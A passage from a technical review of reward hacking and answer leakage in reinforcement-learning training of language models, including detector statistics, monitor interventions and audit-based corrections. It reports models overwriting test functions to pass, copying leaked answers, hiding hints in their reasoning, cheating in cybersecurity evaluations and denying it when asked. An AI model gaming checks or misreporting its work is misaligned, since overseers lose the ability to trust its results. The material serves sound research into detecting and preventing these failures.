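In another design, the model writes the response with the privileged information in its prompt and then learns to produce the same text without it. *IdeaAnchor* does this to train models to propose research ideas from a set of earlier papers. Its designers took about 14,000 published papers and reconstructed how each one built on previous work, along with criteria that a successful idea should meet. The model sees all this, called an anchor, when it writes. The training loss leaves it out:

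loss = −log P(output | earlier papers)

In these methods, a leak passes directly into the training data. If an output contains "the rubric says", training makes the model more likely to write that phrase when there is no rubric. The designers compared several ways to prevent this and trained with a system prompt that gives the model a persona meant to keep it from revealing the anchor.

A persona can remove the wording that reveals a leak while leaving the leaked information in the response. For example, one published anchor comes from a paper on training across machines, some of which may be faulty. Its criteria require a clipping method that adapts to the share of faulty machines, which is essentially the paper's own idea. A response that proposes this method without mentioning any criteria would pass a phrase search, even though the model may have taken the idea from the anchor and written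 the reasoning to fit. In *TeachBack*, responses written under instructions to hide the source had almost no telltale phrases but high copy scores.

### What a keyword count can establish

Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, tracked telltale words throughout training. Their method trains one set of weights as both teacher and student. The teacher writes the sessions, and the objective rewards success while penalising divergence between the two roles. The tasks were travel planning and customer service for an online shop.

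The privileged information came from a larger model's successful sessions and was not a reference answer. It took one of three forms: the tool calls with their arguments, the tool names alone, or a hint that the trained model wrote after reading the session.

The detector searched each of the model's messages for ten words and phrases, including "privileged information", "correct tool calls", "secret" and "hint". One match was enough to count the session as leaking. Some runs also had a penalty of 0.1 for each match.

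When the information was in the prompt, the share of leaking sessions rose during training for all three forms and was highest for tool names alone. The penalty lowered the share only modestly, perhaps partly because it was small. A successful session that mentioned a hint once would still have kept most of its reward. The penalty made no visible difference to task performance.

Penaloza and colleagues then tested the model without the information. Across 300 updates of Qwen3-8B, the share of sessions with a listed word did not meaningfully rise. This is the more useful result because both roles share the same weights, so the habit could easily have carried over.

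The result from Penaloza and colleagues doesn't contradict what Yang and colleagues saw. Yang and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher at every token, and their teacher had a full worked solution. The results also depend on the detector. The word list that Penaloza and colleagues used contains neither "reference" nor "solution", so it would have missed "the reference solution says".

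If the word list, tasks and prompt stay the same, a rising count of matches means the model mentions its privileged information more often. It doesn't show that the model relies on that information more, and a count of zero doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on it. In one published travel-planning session, the model's reasoning includes the line "Avoid mentioning hints, just present the plan logically," which itself contains a listed word. A model that had learned to follow that instruction in its reasoning too would produce no matches, even if it was using a hint.

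Success on new tasks without the privileged information is better evidence that the student has learned something it can use. On held-out shop tasks, Qwen3-8B succeeded 3.4% of the time before training and 23.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. After training with the best form of privileged information, the three versions of the method reached 29.7% to 31.1%. The student clearly learned more than how to talk about hints, although these figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the trained models because they come from each run's best checkpoints.

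### Less checking and backtracking

A model can lose useful habits without ever mentioning a reference. According to Robert and Qader, Shen and colleagues showed that the signal a token receives from the teacher is:

signal = log(P_teacher(token) / P_student(token))

Suppose the student has just factorised 360 correctly and gives the word "Wait" a probability of 0.10, because checking is sensible at this point. The teacher, which has the solution, gives "Wait" a probability of 0.02. The signal is log(0.02/0.10), or about −1.6, so training makes the student less likely to check. But the student had no way of knowing that this factorisation was right, and its factorisation on the next problem may be wrong.

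Kaur and colleagues studied five models that had been trained to reason at length before answering. Robert and Qader report that training with privileged information lowered these models' average accuracy over 16 attempts by up to 17% in relative terms, equivalent to a fall from 60% to about 50%. After this training, the models' reasoning had fewer points at which it could change direction. Models trained mainly to follow instructions improved with the same information, perhaps because their reasoning changed direction less often to begin with.

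Putting a full solution in the teacher's prompt gave the largest gains when tests required short responses, but the effect reversed as the length limit rose. A developer who tests only with a low limit could therefore see an improvement in a model that has become worse at hard problems.

Shorter reasoning is a warning sign here, but it doesn't prove harm. Responses in *TeachBack* were much longer without the solution than with it, but some of the extra tokens were surely repetition. The harm appears when the student is given a problem it can solve only by trying several approaches.

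Average accuracy can hide a loss of variety in a model's solutions. In a study by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on a single attempt from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The privileged information was drawn at random from the model's own correct responses. Common approaches were therefore drawn most often and became more common, while rare ones disappeared.

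The self-distilled model found fewer distinct solutions than a model trained with GRPO. Entropy, which measures how spread out the token probabilities are, did not reveal this, because it was higher in the self-distilled model.

No leakage detector covered so far would catch any of this, because the text has no hidden source. Developers have to compare the student with the starting model, using a generous length limit and many attempts per problem. They should also count how often each model checks or revises its work. Small benchmarks are too noisy for this comparison. The AIME mathematics competition has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by more than three points, and Robert and Qader cite differences of up to fifteen points between random seeds.

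The explanation is plausible but unproven. No study has used the formula to predict which kinds of privileged information will be most harmful, and nearly all the evidence comes from recent preprints on small models, mostly from one family. Another paper in the review found that a teacher helps mainly when the student has made a mistake and otherwise adds little but noise. This finding fits the "Wait" example and suggests applying the teacher's signal only to failed responses.

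### Letting the reference change only the size of an update

Yang and colleagues propose a different use for the teacher. In their method, RLSD, the verifier decides whether training reinforces or penalises a response, and the teacher decides only how strongly each token shares in that. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the response's advantage A from the rewards, as in GRPO.
2. For each token, divide the teacher's probability by the student's. If A is negative, turn the fraction upside down.
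3. Limit the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This is the token's weight.
4. Compute the token's own advantage:

token advantage = A × ((1 − λ) + λ × weight)

The setting λ controls the teacher's influence. It starts at 0.5 and falls to zero over the first 50 steps, after which the method is ordinary GRPO. The teacher's only privileged information is the final answer, without a worked solution.

The weight is always positive, so it can't turn a reward into a penalty within a response. RLSD also reinforces only tokens the student wrote, so "reference" can't enter the way it did in the first example. Yang and colleagues present a formal proof that these properties make the method "structurally immune" to leakage.

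Whether that holds depends on what counts as leakage. The teacher can't change the direction for a single response, but training averages over many responses, and there it can. Take a phrase that has no effect on correctness and appears equally often in rewarded and failed responses. Half the responses succeed, so the advantages are +1 and −1. To show the full effect, set λ to 1:

| Phrase | In a rewarded response | In a failed response | Average |
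|---|---|---|---|
| Any phrase, under GRPO | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Teacher clearly favours it | +1.2 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Teacher clearly disfavours it | +0.8 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

If a phrase doesn't affect the reward, GRPO on average doesn't change how often it appears, but RLSD makes it more common when the teacher favours it. This happens at any success rate between 0 and 100%. Changing the size of updates can therefore favour text that resembles the reference, and if that counts as leakage, RLSD is not immune to it.

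The word "Wait" falls in the last row whenever the teacher, which has the answer in its prompt, is unlikely to check its work. RLSD may therefore also discourage checking, though less strongly. With λ at its actual starting value of 0.5, the average adjustment is 0.1, and it falls to zero by step 50. That small, temporary influence is a better reason to expect little leakage than the claim that RLSD is immune to it.

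The method also rewards any flawed response that the verifier accepts. For example, if the policy copies 24 from an answer file, the response gets a positive advantage. The teacher also has 24 in its prompt, so it will probably give the copied number extra weight.

After 200 steps, RLSD's reported average on five benchmarks that combine images and text was 56.2%, compared with 53.9% for GRPO, 52.5% for self-distillation and 51.5% for the untrained model. But the main experiments count leakage only for the self-distillation variants, not for RLSD, so they don't test the claim that RLSD is immune to leakage.

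The comparison between the two methods is also uneven. Self-distillation used full worked solutions and a learning rate ten times as high, following its original implementation, and either difference could have contributed to its decline. A fair test would use the same reference and learning rate for both methods and count the leaks in each.

### What the reference adds

Before choosing a way to limit leakage, a developer should check whether the reference helps at all. Robert and Qader recommend repeating the training with no privileged information, or with random text in its place. Any gain that still appears in these runs didn't come from the reference.

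In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, a student model did worse when its teacher had the final answer than when the teacher had no extra information. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no extra information, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had hints for each step with the calculations left out. The teacher was a separate, stronger model, so these numbers may not carry over to self-distillation, where Kaur and colleagues found that the final answer alone left the student close to its starting performance.

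Feedback on the student's own work looks more promising. Kara and Ersoy used a critic model that copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Self-distillation from the corrected text beat self-distillation from the reference solution by 5.27 points. The corrected text shifted the teacher's preferences mainly where the student had gone wrong, while the reference solution shifted them at every token, even in correct steps.

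Other methods keep the reference and try to remove its shortcuts. *Purified OPSD* runs the model once more with the answer but without the problem. Whatever this run favours can't come from understanding the problem, so the method subtracts it from the teacher's signal. *AR-OPD* uses two teachers, one with the first half of a worked solution and one with all of it, and trains the student toward a mixture:

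target = P_half + 0.6 × (P_full − P_half)

If the half-informed teacher gives a word a probability of 0.1 and the fully informed one gives it 0.6, the student's target is 0.4. That target still includes more than half of the difference between the two teachers, so it isn't surprising that shortcuts fell by only a little over 20%.

Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when it is no longer provided. They call this established, which seems too strong because no study has compared all the main kinds of information under self-distillation with the same models and tests. It is still a useful working rule. A student can learn to produce the hint "start from the prime factorisation" for a number it has never seen, but the answer 24 helps only with problems whose answer is 24.

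## Measuring how reliable a leakage detector is

Every detector described so far misses some leaks and flags some honest responses. When leaks are rare, even a low error rate on honest responses can produce more false flags than there are leaks.

### One detector on 10,000 rollouts

Suppose 200 of 10,000 rollouts (2%) contain a leaked answer, and a detector flags 80% of the leaked responses (its recall) and 5% of the honest ones (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 160 leaked responses and 490 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged responses that contain a leaked answer, is 160/650, or about 25%. If every flag set the reward to zero, about three honest responses would get a zero for each leaked response that did.

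Precision depends on the leak rate as well as on the detector:

precision = (leak rate × recall) / (leak rate × recall + (1 − leak rate) × false-alarm rate)

A detector with 80% precision when a fifth of the rollouts contain leaks would have only 3% precision if one in 500 did. A developer who fixes most of the leaks should therefore expect a larger share of the remaining flags to be wrong, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

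Overall accuracy hides the problem. This detector classifies 94.7% of the rollouts correctly, but one that never flagged anything would score 98%.

To reach 90% precision with the same recall and leak rate, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.18%. To confirm a rate that low, a developer would have to run the detector on about 1,650 responses known to be honest, even if it raised no false alarms.

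### Adding a second test

A second test on the 650 flagged responses can remove many false alarms. Suppose it has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and the two tests' errors are independent. It then flags 128 of the 160 leaks and about 25 of the 490 honest responses. Precision rises to 84%, but recall falls to 64%. Flagging a response when either test is positive instead raises recall to 96% but lowers precision to 17%.

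These figures hold only if a false alarm from one test doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. Leakage tests often break this condition. For example, n-gram matching and embedding similarity may both flag an honest solution that follows the standard method. If half of the first test's false alarms also trigger the second test, 245 honest responses remain flagged and precision is only 34%. If the second test repeats all the first one's mistakes, precision stays at 25%.

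Two detectors can also miss the same leaks. For example, a phrase list and an n-gram search both miss a paraphrased solution that doesn't mention its source, so using both may add little recall over using one.

A test that replaces the leaked answer and reruns the policy is a better complement to text matching, because the two tests mostly fail for different reasons. A developer can check this by running both on 1,000 responses from an environment without the leak. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their errors are independent, only two or three responses should be flagged by both. If both flag the same 25 responses, their errors are as dependent as in the 34% example.

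### What an F1 score permits

F1, the score in the TRACE and GRIFT comparisons, is calculated from precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first detector has an F1 of 0.38 on the 10,000 rollouts. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would have a precision of 94% and an F1 of 0.86 on a test set in which half the responses contain leaks. An F1 score is therefore of little use for judging how well a detector would work on a training run unless the share of leaks in the test set is known.

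The detectors in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* are an example of how to make this correction. They look for the first sentence in a model's reasoning that states the correct answer. The experimenters gave weaker models progressively longer parts of that reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. If a part already stated the answer, the weaker model could copy it.

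For MATH, the detector uses regular expressions to find the correct answer in a box, after "therefore", or after a phrase such as "the answer is". A looser pattern matches the answer on its own. For GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LSAT (law school admission questions), a judge model reads one sentence with its preceding context. It returns the letter of the option that the sentence concludes is right, or N if the sentence only considers or rejects options.

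The experimenters then labelled 205 candidate sentences by hand and compared the labels with the detectors' results. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures. The MATH values are approximate because the reported recall doesn't correspond exactly to 29 positive sentences.

| Test set | Sentences labelled | Sentences stating the answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate | Precision if 2% stated the answer |
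|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 100 | 29 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | about 3% | about 35% |
| GPQA | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 10% | 15% |
| LSAT | 68 | 21 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 15% | 9% |

The samples are also small. The GPQA recall is based on finding six of seven sentences, which is compatible with a true recall of about 50% to 97%. Because the labels cover only candidate sentences, the error rates may differ for ordinary text.

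A detector with scores like these is good enough for checking whether leakage could explain an overall result. The experimenters removed the parts in which a detector had found the answer and ranked the 12 reasoning models again. The new rankings were similar to the old ones, though less so on GPQA. The correlations were 0.87 on MATH, 0.61 on GPQA and 0.92 on LSAT, where 1 means the same order.

They are weaker evidence about any one model. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA. It may have stated its answers early more often than other models, or the detectors may have made more mistakes on its style of writing. The validation gives error rates for each test set but not for each model, so it can't show which explanation is right. For single responses, the detectors could select cases for a person to read, but they make too many errors to decide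 rewards automatically.

### Test beds with a known start of hacking

Hand labels are slow to produce, and people can miss the same things as a detector. A test bed avoids this by planting a known flaw. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built one called CHERRL for training with rubrics. One judge model grades the response normally, and a second checks for a chosen feature, such as particular words, a friendly closing, self-praise or a fixed format. The policy is trained on the combined reward:

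reward = clean score + 0.5 if the response has the feature

The experimenters record the two parts of the reward separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit the bonus. They date the start to the first step at which the average gap between the combined reward and the clean score passes one threshold and the share of top-scoring responses with the feature passes another. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. Hacking developed in six of eight training runs with Qwen3-4B, starting between step 68 and step 478.

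They then tested detectors on those six runs, giving them the prompts, rubrics, responses, training steps and combined scores, but not the clean scores. The best detector was an agent that compared responses from different steps, looked for a growing pattern and then searched for its start. It found hacking in every run, and its estimate of the start was off by 20 steps on average, compared with 33 for a general coding agent using the same model.

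A simpler monitor read the reasoning and answers of three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores didn't help. The repeated "Unfortunately" openings and closings such as "feel free to ask" stand out only when many responses are compared.

The test doesn't measure false alarms, because Wang, Hao and colleagues left out the two runs in which hacking never developed. A detector that raised an alarm in every run would also have missed none. One version of the agent dated the start of self-praise to within a single step but wrongly described the problem as a format template.

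CHERRL's planted features are visible in the text, unlike the source of a copied answer such as 24. A test bed for leaked answers should plant them in a known share of problems, as the TRACE experiments did, and leave the other problems clean to measure the false-alarm rate. Some leaks should be reachable only by running a command, so that the test also covers agents that find an answer partway through a session.

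### Labelling rollouts from a real run

Developers need labels from the actual training run as well as tests on planted leaks, because a detector may perform differently on leaks that arise during training. Labelling only the flagged rollouts gives the precision but not the recall, because the missed leaks are all among the unflagged ones. A simple random sample of all rollouts also gives a poor estimate of recall, since at a leak rate of 2%, 200 rollouts would contain only about four leaks.

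A stratified sample divides the rollouts into groups and draws from each one separately. This invented example uses 1,000 labels for the 10,000 rollouts:

| Group | Rollouts | Labelled | Leaks found | Estimated leaks in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rewarded | 500 | 200 | 62 | 155 |
| Flagged, not rewarded | 150 | 50 | 2 | 6 |
| Unflagged, rewarded | 3,000 | 600 | 7 | 35 |
| Unflagged, not rewarded | 6,350 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

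Each estimate is the number of rollouts in the group times the share of the sample that contained leaks. Precision is therefore (155 + 6)/650, or about 25%. Among rewarded rollouts, recall is 155/(155 + 35), or about 82%.

Most of the labels go to rewarded rollouts because training reinforces copying in those. The recall estimate is still rough, since finding seven leaks in a sample of 600 is compatible with a recall between about 68% and 92%. The sample of unrewarded rollouts is too small to give a useful figure, because finding no leaks in 150 rollouts still allows for more than 100 leaks in the whole group.

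The full procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the rollouts by whether the detector flagged them, whether they earned reward and what type of task they came from. A detector that works on mathematics may fail on software repair.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and take more from unflagged rewarded rollouts and from tasks with known leaks.
3. Shuffle the samples and hide the flag, the reward and the training step from the people who label them.
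4. Label where the answer came from, using the session log and reruns with a replaced answer where possible. Keep a separate label for unclear cases.
5. Weight the results by group size, as in the table.
6. Repeat with new samples at regular intervals, and whenever the reward jumps, the environment changes or somebody adjusts the detector.

CHERRL includes a good example of the third step. Wang, Hao and colleagues took 120 responses from before, around and after the start of hacking in four runs. Five of the researchers practised on separate examples, then rated each response as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without seeing the training step, the reward or each other's ratings. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level.

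But the raters knew which shortcut to look for, and their agreement doesn't prove they were right, so labels for leaks still need evidence from the session.

Estimates of recall also depend on how the positive examples were found. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a judge model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, its staff revised the judge several times to reduce false positives, then used cases they had found by hand to estimate how often it missed cheating. Cases that people can find are probably easier to detect than average, so this method may overstate recall. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

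### Stronger judges as a second opinion

Stronger judge models can check more responses than people can. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but training did not use its grades.

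On medical responses from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the criteria, wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly rejected 6.8%. The paper calls the last two figures false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all verdicts, since the three figures add up to 100%. If the panel had rejected half of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly credited 20.6% of the rejected ones. Published error rates can be compared reliably only if it is clear what they are percentages of.

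To see what the policy learned in training, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit. With the weak verifier, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on science questions. An error rate measured before training can be badly out of date by the end, because the policy learns to write responses that the verifier gets wrong.

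A stronger judge's errors are still not independent of a weaker one's. The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the stronger one, but the two made nearly the same mix of mistakes. Both gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or merely covered a related topic. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel may share these faults.

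Agreement among judges who use the same rubric can't reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts when it used the rubric, but the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. This reversal exposed a fault in the rubrics, which gave about 90% of their weight to whether a response included something and less than 9% to correctness or things to avoid.

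Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses to each of 300 questions and calculated how probable the policy found those responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

For example, averages of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it give a gap of −0.3. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes more like it would if it could see the rubric.

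Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the scores' own peak. Under the weak verifier, both peaked in the middle of training while the training reward kept rising, so a developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop.

The evidence covers one run per setup, and two curves that rise and then level off will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The measure uses no correctness labels, so the proof that training logs can't identify accepted errors also applies to it. It probably isn't useful for detecting leaked answers, because if the reference answer replaced the rubric, a policy that had memorised the answers would close the gap just as one that had learned to derive them would.

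### Asking the model or reading its reasoning

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it cheated. AISI tried this after its cybersecurity tests, in which models have to find a hidden string by breaking into a simulated system. It counted as cheating any action outside the task's scope or against the task's rules, such as searching the internet for solutions or probing the evaluation software for the answer. Every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

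When asked, the models did not consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it permitted, which may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Asking about a specific action, such as whether the model opened a certain file, should leave less room for misunderstanding than asking whether it cheated, but the session log is more reliable evidence than the model's answer.

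Reading the models' reasoning wasn't reliable either. The models often didn't mention the cheating action, and some considered whether it would be cheating before doing it anyway. AISI concludes that neither method is robust enough to identify cheating.

An admission is still a good reason to inspect a session, but a denial is much weaker evidence that the session is clean. Suppose the policy admits to 40% of the 200 leaks in the 10,000 rollouts and never confesses falsely. Removing the 80 admitted cases leaves 120 leaks in 9,920 rollouts, so the leak rate falls only from 2% to 1.2%. The real reduction could be smaller, because AISI's figures cover only the cheating that its monitor had already found.

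## Acting on flagged responses

Once a detector flags a response, the developer can change the environment, the reward, the verifier or the policy itself. There are six main choices, in roughly the order a developer should consider them:

1. Repair the leak. This comes first because it also stops copies that the detector would miss.
2. Discard the rollout, so that training neither reinforces nor discourages it.
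3. Give the rollout zero reward, so that copying earns no more than failing.
4. Subtract a penalty large enough that copying earns less than failing.
5. Retrain the verifier, as Zhao and colleagues did, if it accepts text that answers nothing.
6. Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) if copying has already become a habit.

Repairing a leak can take days, and some routes to the answer have to stay open because the task needs them. While a route is open, the developer has to choose whether to discard flagged responses, give them zero reward or penalise them.

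### What each choice does to a group

In the group of eight rollouts on the divisors of 360, two derivations and two copies earn a reward of 1, and four failures earn 0. The table shows the advantages under each treatment. The detector flags both copies in the first three columns of numbers, and one copy and one derivation in the last two.

| Treatment of flagged rollouts | Derivations | Copies | Failures | Wrongly flagged derivation | Missed copy |
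|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Discard | +1.41 | no effect | −0.71 | no effect | +1.41 |
| Zero reward | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Penalty of 2 (reward −1) | +1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |
| Penalty of 3 (reward −2) | +1.15 | −1.61 | +0.23 | −1.61 | +1.15 |

The discard row removes flagged rollouts before calculating the mean. Removing them afterwards would leave the other advantages at +1 and −1.

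If an honest derivation is flagged by mistake, discarding it does the least harm, because the group only loses a good example. Zero reward discourages the derivation as much as it would a failed response, and a penalty discourages it more. A copied answer that goes undetected gets more than +1 under every treatment.

The heaviest penalty pulls the group's mean below zero, so the four failures get a positive advantage and training reinforces wrong answers. It also increases the standard deviation, which lowers the derivations' advantage. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a JetBrains coding model that avoids this second problem. Its training subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under that rule, raising the penalty from 2 to 3 would increase each derivation's advantage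 from 1.14 to 1.43, but the failures would still get +0.29.

The choice between discarding, zeroing and penalizing copied responses matters most on problems the policy cannot solve. If two of eight rollouts copy the answer and the other six fail, discarding the copies leaves six equal rewards and zeroing them leaves eight, so every advantage is zero either way. Training then neither reinforces nor discourages the copies. Only a penalty discourages them. If each copy's reward is −1, the copies get an advantage of −1.73 and the failures get +0.58.

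False alarms are the greater danger on easy problems. If all eight rollouts derive the answer and the detector wrongly flags one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the developer subtracts 1 or 0.01 from its reward, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. *GDEPO* (2026) proves more generally that a correct response can get a negative advantage when the reward has components besides correctness. Discarding the flagged rollout avoids this, so it is safer on problems the policy usually solves.

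### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty works only if copying earns less on average than trying honestly. If every copy passes the verifier, copying still pays better when

reward × (1 − solve rate) > penalty × (recall − false-alarm rate)

The left side is what the policy gains by copying, and the right side is the extra penalty it can expect for doing so. The detector in the reliability example has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so the penalty must exceed 1.33 times the reward on problems the policy never solves and 0.67 times the reward on problems it solves half the time.

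Giving flagged responses zero reward fails this test on unsolvable problems, because one copy in five still goes undetected and receives a reward of 1, while honest attempts receive 0. The formula also assumes that the detector's recall stays the same as the policy changes, so a developer has to keep measuring it.

### A benchmark on Qwen3-4B

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda built a coding environment with a deliberate flaw to compare ways of acting on flagged responses. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* describes their latest results. The prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but if the response defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests. Code earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3.0 for passing whichever tests run.

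Before training, Qwen3-4B overwrote or tried to overwrite the tests in only 0.09% of responses. In the first round of experiments, in 2025, it found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training, about 79% of its responses were hacks.

That round compared penalties, discarding and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model during training to exploit the loophole, so that it will link hacking to the instruction, then removes the instruction when the model is in use. The detectors were the true labels, a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge model. Each method had three runs with different random seeds, which set choices such as problem order.

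| Intervention | Result over three runs |
|---|---|
| None | about 79% of responses hacked |
| Penalty, true labels | about 0% |
| Discard, true labels | 0.9% |
| Penalty, labels made 90% accurate | 15% on average, with one run hacking heavily |
| Penalty, probe | 0% |
| Discard, probe | one run hacked |
| Discard, judge | two runs hacked |
| Inoculation prompting | from low rates to almost complete hacking |

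*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper covering the coding environment and a medical environment, reports that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the loophole. It also warns that results vary between runs. In most runs the model either avoided hacking or hacked heavily, so an average over three runs is not very informative. A method that fails in 30% of runs has a 34% chance of showing no failure in three runs, but only a 3% chance in ten.

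The second round used ten seeds and 400 steps, and the results were worse. Hacking occurred in every run without a monitor and in most runs with a simple penalty from a probe or a judge. Discarding rollouts flagged by a probe did not eliminate hacking, and discarding those flagged by a judge brought no benefit.

The probe's training data probably explains its apparent reversal better than luck does. The first probe was trained on examples of the loophole itself, while the standard probe in the second round was trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on responses from three earlier runs, it again suppressed hacking, including on seeds that were not in its training data. A developer who has examples of a leak from one run should therefore use them to train the detector for the next.

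Detector accuracy measured before training did not predict these results well. Wong and colleagues simulated weaker detectors by randomly flipping true labels. At 70% and 90% accuracy, the simulated detectors matched or outperformed real detectors that were at least as accurate, presumably because random errors have no pattern for a policy to learn. The four judge models they compared also scored about the same before training, but policies trained with the more capable GLM 5.1 ended at 19.4% on the coding problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

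Hacking also depended on problem difficulty. With a 90% accurate detector, the average reward was 0.8 for a hack and about 1.25 for an honest attempt once the policy could solve 35% of the problems. The two rewards would be equal at a solve rate of 20%, the average before training, so hacking gave a higher reward on any problem the policy solved less often than that. On an easier set, with a starting solve rate of 49%, only 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later.

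Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. Light penalties that the detector seldom triggered did not reduce hacking. A penalty of twice the reward, scaled to the detector's score, caused 40% of runs to degenerate into incorrect answers.

One study recommends using easier problems, a stronger judge and a lower threshold for flagging, and discarding rollouts instead of penalising them when the detector is a probe. In the medical environment, which partly rewarded agreement with a patient's wrong suggestion, these changes cut hacking by 22 to 23 points compared with no monitor. In a biography task, where the model invented facts to appear detailed, the judge cut hacking by 86 points but the probe by only 9. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, so it suits discarding better than penalising. All these results come from one small model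 that answered without written reasoning.

### Discounts, filters and earlier checkpoints

A developer can also multiply the reward by a discount instead of subtracting a fixed amount. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared the two approaches by changing the advantages of suspicious rollouts, and the discount worked better. It mainly affected hacks with high rewards, while subtraction also penalized rollouts that had earned almost nothing. If the detector wrongly flags an honest failure that earned zero reward, a discount leaves the reward at zero.

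If the discount is too small, training still reinforces copying, only more slowly. For example, if the developer halves the reward of the two copies on the divisor problem, their advantage is still positive, at +0.30.

Khalifa and colleagues found that flat penalties held the cheating rate below 20% on the arithmetic puzzles in Countdown-Code, and that larger penalties worked better than smaller ones. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating faster, but it lowered the rate of real solutions early in training, and that rate only partly recovered. Removing the cheating examples from the demonstrations before reinforcement learning kept the cheating rate near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

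The right checkpoint to return to depends on when the policy learned to cheat. If it learned from its demonstrations, every checkpoint from reinforcement learning already has the behavior, so the developer has to filter the demonstrations and restart from before the policy was trained on them. If it learned to copy during reinforcement learning, the developer can run the replacement test on each saved policy and return to the last one that rarely submits the wrong leaked answer. Going back is worth the lost training mainly when the policy keeps looking for answers after the repair or has begun to cheat on other tasks.

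### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use correctness labels on some of the accepted responses to change the update directly. They call the method projected audit correction. In their language-model experiment, one training round works as follows:

1. Sample eight responses to each of two prompts and run the verifier.
2. Audit each accepted response with a fixed probability, such as one in four. An audit reveals whether the response is really correct.
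3. Estimate the direction in the model's weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest. Call it a.
4. Estimate the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Call it e. If the audit probability is one in four, each error found counts four times, to stand in for those nobody checked.
5. Remove from e the part that points along a.
6. Make the usual GRPO update, then move the weights against what remains of e.

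The fifth step is the projection:

correction = e − (e·a / ‖a‖²) × a

Without the projection, moving the model away from incorrect responses that the verifier accepts could also lower the rate of correct responses, because the same weights produce both. The projection leaves the growth in the acceptance rate unchanged, so if the verifier accepts every correct response, any fall in accepted errors must come with a rise in correct responses.

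Suppose a model has only two weights, with a = (1, 0) and e = (3, 4). An ordinary update along a raises acceptance at a rate of 1 and accepted errors at a rate of e·a = 3, so correct responses fall at a rate of 2. The projection turns e into (0, 4). Subtracting half of that from the update gives (1, −2). Acceptance still rises at a rate of 1, but accepted errors now fall at a rate of 5, so correct responses rise at a rate of 6.

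The correction has to be strong enough to outweigh the pressure from the verifier:

strength × ‖correction‖² > e·a

In the example, 16 × strength must exceed 3, so any strength above about 0.19 works. The theorem also requires the audits to cover every accepted error the policy produces. Partial audits can be enough if the errors they find point in a similar direction to the ones they miss, and this remains true as the policy changes.

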